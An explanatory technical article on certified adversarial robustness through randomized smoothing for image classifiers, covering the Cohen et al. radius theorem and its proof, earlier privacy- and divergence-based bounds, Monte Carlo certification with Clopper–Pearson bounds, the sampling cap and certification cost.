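# Certified robustness by randomized smoothing, and why its guarantees weaken as perturbations grow

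## What does a robustness certificate promise?

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a machine-learning classifier's answer. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs an ordinary model on each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. The size of the majority determines a distance, and no change to the input shorter than that distance can alter the returned answer. The proof works for any model, including networks too large for most other kinds of proof. But it covers fewer inputs as the distance grows, and how much of that decline is avoidable remains partly open.

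### Small changes and their size

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For a colour photograph, the numbers are the red, green and blue brightness at each pixel, so a 224 × 224 picture is a list of 150,528 numbers, or coordinates. That is a usual size for ImageNet, the field's standard large test, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits) are easier tests. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the highest-scoring one.

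An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input to change its predicted label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs. It reported that an imperceptible change to a test image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction, and that the same altered images often misled other networks trained on different data. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network that recognises a panda labels the picture a gibbon after each pixel value changes by about one brightness level out of 255. Some attacks are visible but easy to overlook. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the example of stickers on a stop sign, which can mislead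 a network even though drivers can still read it.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes matter because their effects add up across coordinates. Take a model that multiplies each of n coordinates by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, so the total shift grows with n even when ε is tiny. Networks are not linear, but they seem to be linear enough for a similar method to work. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. The weakness remains after a decade of research, and the title of a theoretical paper from this year states its result: *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

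Calling a change "small" requires a norm, a rule that combines the changes to each coordinate into a single size. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness level is 1/255, or about 0.004. If k coordinates each change by t, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is t√k. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, an ℓ2 perturbation of 1.0 could therefore change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8.

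A change that touches the whole picture can be small in the ℓ∞ norm but large in the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ limit of 8 levels lets an attacker change all 150,528 coordinates by 8 levels each, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 12. Changing every coordinate by just one level, as in the panda picture, gives a length of about 1.5. So although an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 seems generous for a change to a single pixel, a guarantee at that radius would not cover the one-level change to the whole picture.

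### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

An empirical defence is one that has withstood the attacks people have tried on it, which doesn't show that it would withstand others. The most successful is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version to cut a network's error on their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. That figure applies to one method of searching for perturbations, and a better method may find more. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) describes how claims of robustness tended to be overturned. Researchers proposed a training scheme called distillation as a robust defence, and others soon broke it. Another group argued that the slight movements of a real camera would spoil adversarial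 examples, but someone later built examples that survive rotation and scaling.

A certified defence provides a proof, for a given input, that no perturbation in a stated set changes the prediction. The guarantee holds against any attack restricted to that set, including attacks not yet invented.

For an ordinary network, such a proof means finding the smallest lead that the current label's score has over any rival among all inputs within distance r of x. If that lead is still positive, the label cannot change anywhere in the region. Exact methods (also called complete) solve this minimisation problem outright and report whether a harmful perturbation exists. The most common building block of these networks, the ReLU, passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero. Once it is known which of the two each ReLU does, the network is linear and the problem is easy, but N undecided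 ReLUs allow up to 2^N combinations. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in their survey *SoK* that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. According to Cohen and colleagues, no exact method had by 2019 scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and even those networks had to be trained in a way that limits what they can express.

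Conservative methods (sound but incomplete) compute a guaranteed lower bound on the lead instead. They never certify a fragile input, but they may fail to certify a robust one. The simplest, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each input coordinate could take and computes the resulting ranges layer by layer. Its bound is loose because it doesn't track how values depend on each other. Suppose a unit computes a − b, where a and b can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The method assigns the unit a range from −1 to 1, even if a and b both copy the same pixel and the true value is always 0. The next layer then starts from this inflated range.

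Tighter bounds take more computation. Li, Xie and Li report that one linear-programming method needs hours to days for a single input to a typical CIFAR-10 model, and still certifies radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than exact verification does. In networks of more than ten layers, the bounds become so loose that methods of this family certify nothing useful. Interval propagation runs on ImageNet-sized models, but its bounds there are trivial.

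By 2019, neither exact nor conservative verification had produced a usable certificate for an ImageNet classifier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and the winning tool in their contest combines conservative bounds with exact case-splitting. But methods without random noise can now certify ImageNet classifiers, since *LipNeXt* (2026) certifies billion-parameter networks whose design limits how fast the output can change with the input.

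### Certified radius and certified accuracy

The certified radius of an input is the perturbation size below which the proof guarantees that the classifier's output won't change. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. The following five inputs are invented.

| Input | True class | Returned class | Certified radius (ℓ2) | Counts at r = 0.5 | Counts at r = 1.0 |
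|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 1.4 | yes | yes |
| 2 | dog | dog | 0.7 | yes | no |
| 3 | ship | ship | 0.3 | no | no |
| 4 | truck | car | 1.1 | no | no |
| 5 | horse | none (abstains) | none | no | no |

Three of the five answers are right, so accuracy without an attack is 60%. Certified accuracy is 40% at radius 0.5, 20% at 1.0 and zero at 1.5. It cannot increase with r, because an input that fails at one radius also fails at every larger one. The classifier abstains on input 5 because the noisy samples do not support any answer at the required confidence.

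Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Input 3 might withstand every perturbation of length 0.5 even though the proof is too weak to show it, or a harmful perturbation just longer than 0.3 might exist. We cannot tell which is true from the number alone.

The prediction for input 4 is wrong, yet it has a larger certified radius than two of the correct predictions. Lecuyer and colleagues track such cases with a separate measure, the share of certified predictions that are correct. At radius 1.0, the table has two certified predictions, one of which is correct, so the measure is 50%.

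### What the proof leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer is constant, but that answer can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class with probability 0.75 everywhere. It gets a certificate at every point but is useless. They add that an input an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, so a certificate does not show that the input is clean. Input 4, for example, could be a photograph of a truck that someone has altered so that the classifier labels it "car" by a wide margin. They suggest that today's certificates may offer more "security theater" than security.

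That verdict seems too strong for certified accuracy, which researchers measure on clean test inputs with known labels. If the clean photograph has the right label and a certified radius of 1.0, every altered version within that distance also gets the right label. However, the operator of a deployed system cannot infer from an arriving input and its certificate that nobody has tampered with the input. Cullen and colleagues are right that the word "guarantee" encourages people to make this inference.

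The proof also covers only changes that are small in the ℓ2 norm. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees preserves its content but changes the pixel values along nearly every edge, and the ℓ2 length of that change can be far larger than any radius in the table. A sticker that turns a hundred coordinates from black to white makes a change of ℓ2 length 10.

With randomized smoothing, the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote among the base classifier's answers on noisy copies of the image. The base classifier is an ordinary network that remains as fragile as before, and anyone who runs it alone on the clean image has no certificate. Because the vote is estimated from a finite number of noisy samples, there is also a small chance that a stated radius is too large. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial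 Robustness*, gives 0.001 as the usual setting for this failure probability.

### Where smoothing came from

Noise had worked poorly as a defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise added to each pixel, the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples. Random changes mostly cancel out in the sums that an adversarial perturbation pushes in one direction. In 2018 researchers found a way to prove robustness using noise, by also adding it at prediction time and averaging over many draws.

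Lecuyer and colleagues based their proof on differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics from a database. It requires enough randomness in the computation that altering one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Ignoring the constant, a perturbation of the covered size can shrink the leading label's average score by at most a factor of e^ε and raise any other label's by at most the same factor. The leading label therefore stays ahead if its score starts at more than e^(2ε) times that of every other label. Their system, PixelDP, gave the first certified ImageNet classifier. It had 60% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, equivalent to changing one coordinate by about 25 levels, and lost 8.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

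Later that year, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) replaced the privacy argument with one from information theory in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*. They used Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, to show that the winning label cannot change as long as the distributions of answers for the original and perturbed inputs stay close enough. Their argument gave larger radii from the same noise.

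Both bounds still understated the robustness of the smoothed classifier. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues, who gave randomized smoothing its present name, derived the largest radius that can be certified knowing only how often the base classifier returns each class. They reported 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, five times the radius for the PixelDP figure.

The formula uses the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation σ sets the curve's width, and about 68% of draws fall within one σ of the mean. The cumulative distribution function Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and σ = 1, is at most z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, Φ(2) ≈ 0.977 and Φ(3) ≈ 0.9987. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the corresponding z, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2.

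In its simplest form, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where σ is the noise level and p_A, the top-class probability, is the chance that the base classifier returns the winning class on a noisy copy of the input. The useless classifier that returns one class with probability 0.75 has a radius of about 0.67σ at every input. Because Φ⁻¹ rises slowly over most of its range, a large radius requires p_A close to 1. A radius of σ requires a p_A of 0.84, 2σ requires 0.977, and 3σ requires 0.9987.

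## How does averaging over noise produce a guaranteed radius?

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) comes from a worst-case analysis. Suppose we know only how often the base classifier returns the winning class on noisy copies of an input. We want the lowest rate at which it could return that class on noisy copies of a nearby input. Cohen and colleagues solved this problem exactly, using only one idea from statistics and some one-dimensional arithmetic.

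### The smoothed classifier and the theorem

Write f for the base classifier and η for a noise vector whose coordinates are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In this notation, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = c).

The base classifier f divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each class. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and the smoothed classifier g returns the class whose region holds the largest share of that cloud. If x moves a short way, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so each class's share changes only gradually, even where the output of f changes abruptly.

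The theorem puts a number on "gradually". Let p_A be the probability of the top class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ whose ℓ2 length is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The statement stays true with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, which matters because in practice both probabilities are estimated from samples. The other classes together have probability at most 1 − p_A, so 1 − p_A is always an upper bound on p_B. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and substituting this bound for p_B reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

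The short form can certify a much smaller radius than the full formula when the losing votes scatter over many classes. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.77σ and the short one only 0.25σ. With p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.3, the full formula gives 0.14σ and the short one gives no certificate. Cohen and colleagues use the short form because they observed that the votes not going to the top class typically go to a single runner-up. In that case 1 − p_A is close to the true p_B, so the two formulas give similar radii.

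The theorem holds for any f, even a random one. The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. This makes sense because Gaussian noise can land anywhere in the space, so p_A equals 1 only if f returns the same class essentially everywhere, in which case no perturbation can change the vote.

### The proof for two classes

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f returns A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of an input x, with p_A above one half. Let δ be a fixed perturbation with ℓ2 length ‖δ‖. The noisy copies of x + δ have the same distribution as those of x, shifted by δ. To prove that g(x + δ) = A, we must show that f returns A on more than half of these shifted copies.

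Since f is otherwise unknown, the region where it returns A could be any region that holds a share p_A of the original cloud. The worst case is the region that holds the smallest share of the shifted cloud. If even that share exceeds one half, g(x + δ) = A for every such f.

The worst region contains a share p_A of the original cloud and as little of the shifted cloud as possible. Adding a point increases the region's share of both clouds. We therefore add points in order, starting where the shifted cloud is thinnest relative to the original, and stop when the region's share of the original cloud reaches p_A.

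For two Gaussian clouds, this relative density has a simple form. Let s be the position of a point along the direction of δ, measured from x. The density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original is

exp((s‖δ‖ − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²).

The ratio depends only on s and increases with it. With σ = 0.5 and ‖δ‖ = 0.5, the ratio is exp(2s − 0.5), which equals 0.22 at s = −0.5, 1 at the midpoint s = 0.25, and 4.5 at s = 1.

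Now suppose a candidate region includes a small patch near s = 1 that holds 0.01 of the original cloud and about 0.045 of the shifted cloud. Replacing it with an unused patch near s = −0.5, which also holds 0.01 of the original cloud but only about 0.002 of the shifted one, leaves p_A unchanged and lowers the share of A in the shifted cloud by about 0.043. Such swaps remain possible until the region consists of every point with s below some cut-off. The worst region is therefore a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the boundary is perpendicular to δ.

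The guarantee rests on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from the theory of statistical tests. A statistician sees one observation and must decide which of two distributions it came from. Among all rules with the same false-alarm rate, the one that detects the second distribution most often chooses it wherever the ratio of the second density to the first exceeds a cut-off. In smoothing, the observation is a noisy image, and the two distributions are those of the noisy copies of x and of x + δ. The worst possible base classifier is the best possible detector of the perturbation. It returns B wherever the density ratio exceeds the cut-off, and its false-alarm rate is 1 − p_A. The vote is safe as long as even this classifier returns B on fewer than half of the noisy copies of x + δ.

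The rest is one-dimensional. Along any fixed direction, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the half-space that holds a share p_A of the original cloud has its boundary at s = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The centre of the shifted cloud lies ‖δ‖ closer to that boundary, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖. Dividing by σ converts the distance to standard deviations, and the half-space therefore holds a share

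Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the shifted cloud. Because Φ(0) = 0.5, this share exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The direction of δ has dropped out of the calculation, so the guarantee covers every perturbation shorter than that radius.

### A worked example

If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.977, then Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2.0 and R ≈ 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0. The boundary of the worst half-space is about 1.0 from x, and each step towards it reduces the guaranteed vote for A.

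| Length of the perturbation | Lowest possible probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.977 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.31 |

The first quarter-unit of perturbation lowers the top class's probability under noise by at most 0.04, and the fourth lowers it by up to 0.19, because the decision boundary starts in the thin tail of the noise distribution and ends up in its dense middle.

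The noise in this example is far larger than the perturbation. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, a noise vector with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, compared with a certified radius of 1.0. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise "drowns out" the perturbation, which is a fair description if one counts only the noise along δ, whose standard deviation is 0.5. The two clouds are identical in the other 150,527 directions, so the noise there has no effect on how easily the shift can be detected.

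The one half in the last step of the proof comes from majority voting, and another threshold can replace it. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, apply the same argument to a safety filter that flags harmful combinations of text and image. They want to prove that an attacker cannot get a flagged input through. If the filter flags everything whose smoothed score exceeds a threshold q, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With the numbers above and q = 0.3, the radius rises from 1.0 to 1.26. However, the lower threshold means the filter acts on weaker evidence and presumably flags more harmless inputs.

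Delattre and colleagues consider an attacker who can change both words and pixels. The density ratio for the pair is the product of the text and image ratios, so the budgeting argument has to rank points by that product to find the worst region. They show that this region generally cannot be built from one cut-off for text and another for images. Certifying the two parts separately and combining the results can therefore miss an attack that respects both limits and still changes the decision.

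### More than two classes

With many classes, the top class may already have less than half the probability, and it loses once a rival overtakes it. The proof therefore uses the lemma twice, once to find the region that leaves A with the smallest share of the shifted cloud, and once to find the region that gives a chosen rival B the largest share. Both regions are half-spaces with boundaries perpendicular to δ. The region for A lies on the side away from the shift, and the region for B lies on the side toward which the cloud moves.

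After the shift, A keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and B gets at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two are equal when

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ = Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ,

and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the full formula. The factor of one half appears because the perturbation can work on both sides of the contest at once, lowering the leader while it raises the rival.

In the earlier case with p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, A and B tie at a shift of 0.77σ, where each has about 30% of the vote. The remaining 39% goes to other classes in the slab between the two half-spaces. If B is the runner-up, every other rival started with a smaller share and needs at least as long a perturbation to tie with A, so the same radius covers them too.

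### Why nobody can certify a larger ball from the same facts

Each step of the proof finds the actual worst case and not merely a bound on it. This leads to a second theorem. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has exactly the stated p_A and p_B at x and yet loses the vote at x + δ. The classifier is the one from the proof: it returns A on the first half-space, B on the second, and other classes in between. (The theorem requires p_A + p_B to be at most 1, so that the half-spaces do not overlap. Bounds that break this condition can always be improved by lowering the one on p_B to 1 − p_A.)

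So a method that uses only σ, p_A and p_B cannot certify any perturbation outside the ball, in any direction. A larger certificate requires more information about f. The result also explains why Gaussian noise goes with the ℓ2 norm. Euclidean distance enters the set-up only through the shape of the noise, and the set of perturbations that the noise protects against is exactly an ℓ2 ball. Other noise distributions lead to certified regions with other shapes.

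The certified radius is "tight" in the sense that the vote counts alone cannot justify a larger one. A particular network may still keep its answer just outside that radius, because it is probably not a half-space perpendicular to the attack. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, although its certified radius at one point can be made arbitrarily close to zero. How far real networks remain robust beyond their certified radius has to be measured empirically.

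There is no gap for a linear classifier with two classes, which computes a weighted sum wᵀx + b and returns A if the result is positive and B if it is negative. Its decision boundary is flat, and the distance from x to that boundary is |wᵀx + b| divided by the length of w. For example, with weights w = (3, 4), b = −2 and input x = (0.8, 0.9), the sum is 2.4 + 3.6 − 2 = 4 and the length of w is 5, so the distance is 0.8. No perturbation shorter than this can change the answer, but a slightly longer one pointed straight at the boundary does.

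Smoothing leaves this classifier unchanged, because a symmetric cloud always has more than half its mass on the side of the boundary where its centre lies. The share on that side is Φ(0.8/σ), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(Φ(0.8/σ)) = 0.8, which is the exact distance. The noise level cancels:

| σ | p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9993 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.788 | 0.8 |

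In this example, the theorem's hypothetical worst-case classifier is the actual classifier, for an attack perpendicular to its boundary. Since R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), doubling the noise would double the radius only if p_A stayed the same. For a linear classifier, p_A falls by just enough to cancel the gain, so smoothing measures existing robustness without adding any. A larger σ increases the radius only where p_A falls more slowly than it does for a linear classifier.

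### The same guarantee as a limit on slope

A second proof leads to the same radius and is often easier to use. A function's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the smoothed vote share of every class had a known Lipschitz constant, a certificate would follow, because the constant would limit how fast the leading class's share could fall and a rival's could rise.

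Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that this plain version works but misses most of the available radius when the vote is lopsided. They prove that the average of any function with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. Even a unanimous vote, which leads by 1, then certifies a radius of only 1/(2 × 0.80/σ) ≈ 0.63σ. The radius is this small because a single Lipschitz constant has to allow for the fastest rate everywhere, while the worst-case vote share in the worked example's table falls fastest near one half and slowly near 0.977.

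The remedy is to measure the share on a different scale. Write p(x) for the smoothed share of one class. Salman and colleagues prove that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so a perturbation of length σ can change the transformed share by at most 1, wherever it starts. In the worked example, the transformed share starts at 2.0 and can fall by at most 0.5 with each quarter-unit of perturbation. This gives lower bounds of 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, which reproduce the table.

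To prove the slope limit, consider a tiny movement of x when p(x) has a given value p. By the same exchange argument as before, p(x) changes fastest when the class occupies a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the movement. The rate is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule the heights cancel and the transformed share changes at a rate of at most 1/σ.

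(The same formula shows that the plain constant was twice as large as it had to be. The standard bell curve is never higher than about 0.40, so 0.40/σ is enough, and the ceiling on the radius rises to 1.25σ. It is still a ceiling, whereas the transformed version has none.)

A perturbation δ lowers the top class's transformed share, Φ⁻¹(p_A), by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises a rival's, Φ⁻¹(p_B), by at most the same amount. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, so the top class stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖ is less than (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is the radius in Cohen's theorem.

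The slope version also applies to more than votes. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, prove a closely related result for any list of scores between 0 and 1 that someone averages over Gaussian noise. If one averaged score is high enough above another, no perturbation of length ρ can reverse their order. The condition is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(higher score) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ lower score,

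which is the same calculation in another arrangement. The difference is that class probabilities compete for a total of 1, while these scores need not. Two pixels can have averaged importance scores of 0.9 and 0.7, for example, and their order is then safe up to ρ = 0.38σ. Levine and colleagues needed this freedom because they wanted to certify explanations, in which every pixel has its own score.

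### How much the exact bound gained

Cohen and colleagues rewrote the two earlier bounds, from Lecuyer and colleagues and from Li and colleagues, in a common notation, which makes a direct comparison possible. For p_A = 0.977 and p_B = 0.023, the formulas give these values:

| Bound | Main tool | Radius | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | differential privacy | 0.53σ | 0.27 |
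| Li and colleagues | Rényi divergence | 1.63σ | 0.81 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Neyman–Pearson lemma | 2.00σ | 1.00 |

All three rows use the same classifier, noise and votes. Most of the improvement comes from the second bound, and the exact bound adds a little under a quarter to it.

The privacy argument is so loose because its two numbers, the factor (e^β) and the added constant (γ), must hold for every possible event. For Gaussian noise and β between 0 and 1, a standard privacy result allows γ = 1.25 exp(−σ²β²/(2‖δ‖²)). In the example, the best choice is β = 1, which makes γ about 0.22 at a perturbation of 0.53σ. The argument then guarantees the leader only (0.977 − 0.22)/e ≈ 0.28 of the vote and allows the rival up to 0.023e + 0.22 ≈ 0.28, so the certificate ends there. In the true worst case at the same perturbation, given by the half-space formula, the leader still has 93% of the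 vote.

The argument from Rényi divergence compares how far the distribution of answers must move before the winner can change with how far apart the two noise clouds are. Turning a split of 0.977 to 0.023 into an even one requires a divergence of at least 1.85. (Rényi divergence has an adjustable order, and this figure uses order 1.4, which gives about the best radius here.) At the same order, the divergence between the two noise clouds is 0.7(‖δ‖/σ)². Passing two distributions through the same classifier can never increase the divergence between them, so the winner cannot change while 0.7(‖δ‖/σ)² is less than 1.85, which means while ‖δ‖ is less than about 1.63σ.

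Both quantities are correct, but the step between them introduces slack. A classifier that reports only A or B discards nearly all the detail in a noisy image, so its answers diverge less than the clouds do. The bound is calculated as though the classifier could preserve all of the divergence between the clouds. This certificate therefore stops at 1.63σ, although the worst half-space still gives A about 64% of the vote there.

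## How is the radius measured, and what does it cost?

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) depends on the top-class probability p_A, which nobody can compute exactly for a large neural network because the region where the network returns the top class has no simple description. Even a grid with two points per coordinate would require 2^150,528 runs of the network for one ImageNet photograph.

We can instead estimate p_A from a finite number of noisy copies. The estimate's error depends on the number of samples and on p_A, but not on the number of coordinates, so a photograph needs no more samples than a list of ten numbers with the same p_A. However, because p_A is estimated, the certificate holds only with high probability, and certifying a large radius takes very many samples.

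### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Cohen and colleagues use one procedure to return a class and another to return a class with a radius. The first, PREDICT, runs the base classifier on n noisy copies of the input and counts the votes for the two most frequent classes. It then computes the probability that the same number of fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly. If that probability is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise, it abstains. With α = 0.001, a 67 to 33 vote passes this test, but a 66 to 34 vote does not. The probability that PREDICT returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer is at most α.

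Prediction takes little compute. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and 100 samples, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per image and classified 65% of images correctly. It abstained on 12% of images, and this rate fell to 4% with 1,000 samples and 1% with 10,000.

CERTIFY needs far more samples, because it has to estimate p_A closely. It has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies (100 in the experiments) and pick the most frequent class.
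2. Run it on a fresh and much larger batch (100,000) and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from this count.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The two batches have to be separate. If the same votes both picked the class and estimated its probability, the estimate would tend to be too high, because a class is more likely to be picked when it gets extra votes by chance. A wrong pick in step 1 does not weaken the guarantee. Any class other than the most probable one has a probability of at most one half, so its lower bound will almost always be below one half, and CERTIFY then abstains.

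Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. Suppose k of the n votes go to the chosen class. The bound is the smallest value of the true probability p for which the chance of getting k or more votes exceeds α. For example, if 97,700 of 100,000 votes agree and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.9755. The certified radius is then 1.97σ, compared with the 2.00σ that an exact p_A of 0.977 would give.

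### What the failure probability covers

The failure probability α limits the chance, over the random noise, that CERTIFY returns a false certificate, meaning a class and a radius within which the smoothed classifier's answer changes. This limit applies to each input separately, including one that an attacker has picked. With the usual α of 0.001, a run over 50,000 images could produce up to 50 false certificates on average. The real number is probably much smaller, because a slightly overstated radius is false only if a harmful perturbation lies in the thin shell between the correct radius and the stated one.

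The allowance also covers only one run. If an operator runs CERTIFY ten times on an image and keeps the largest radius, the chance that this radius is overstated rises to nearly 1%.

The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which takes infinitely many votes, but a deployed system runs PREDICT with a finite number. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this difference. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can reduce the winning class to slightly more than half the vote. The ideal classifier's answer stays the same, but PREDICT usually abstains because the sampled votes are nearly tied. The certificate therefore protects against wrong answers much better than against abstentions.

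One remedy is to certify a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear margin. By the half-space formula, guaranteeing that this class keeps 75% of the vote shortens the radius by 0.67σ. At that share, PREDICT abstains only about 3% of the time with 100 samples.

### The sampling cap

The best result that CERTIFY can get is a unanimous vote. If the true probability is p, all n votes agree with probability pⁿ, so the Clopper–Pearson bound rules out every p for which pⁿ is at most α. The bound is then α^(1/n), and the radius is

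R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This is the sampling cap, the largest radius that n samples can certify. It applies even to a classifier that returns the same class everywhere, whose true radius is infinite. For α = 0.001, the cap grows slowly with n:

| Samples | Radius if all votes agree | Radius if 97.7% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.73σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.91σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.97σ |
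| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.99σ |

When p_A is 0.977, 10,000 samples are enough to certify nearly the full radius. Finite sampling mainly reduces the certified radius of the most robust inputs, whose votes are unanimous or nearly so.

The cap grows slowly because the bell curve has thin tails. For large n, α^(1/n) is close to 1 − ln(1/α)/n, so with α = 0.001, n unanimous votes can only rule out a dissenting share above about 6.9/n. A radius of 4σ requires a dissenting share of at most 1 − Φ(4), or 0.0000317, so it takes about 6.9/0.0000317 ≈ 220,000 agreeing samples. A radius of 5σ takes about 24 million. These counts assume that every sample agrees. At 100,000 samples, one dissenting vote lowers the radius from 3.81σ to 3.74σ.

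Accepting more risk hardly helps, since increasing α tenfold, to 0.01, raises the cap at 100,000 samples only to 3.91σ. A much stricter α likewise reduces the radius only slightly.

As the radius grows, certified accuracy declines gradually and then drops to zero at the cap. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, the cap is 0.95, so no image can get a certificate at radius 1.0, however robust the classifier is. The cap is the same multiple of σ in any number of dimensions. More noise raises it in proportion but also makes the images harder to classify.

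### The cost of one certificate

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image, using one graphics processor (GPU). Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that 50,000 ImageNet images, at 110 seconds each, would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 of them. At the same speed, drawing the samples for a 4σ radius would take four minutes per image, and for a 5σ radius more than seven hours.

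Certification is still slow on faster hardware, partly because networks have grown too. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that ordinary smoothing took 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image with a newer network design and a data-centre GPU. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, a small CIFAR-10 network took 691 seconds per image.

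### Better statistics

The safest savings come from using the votes more efficiently. Voráček offers two improvements, and both keep the guarantee for every input.

The first is a tighter bound. A count of n votes has only n + 1 possible outcomes, so the Clopper–Pearson method can return only n + 1 bounds, the largest of which is α^(1/n). If the true p_A is higher than that, the bound can never overstate it, and the allowed failure probability goes unused. Voráček uses it by adding a random number W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After a unanimous vote, the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n) instead of α^(1/n).

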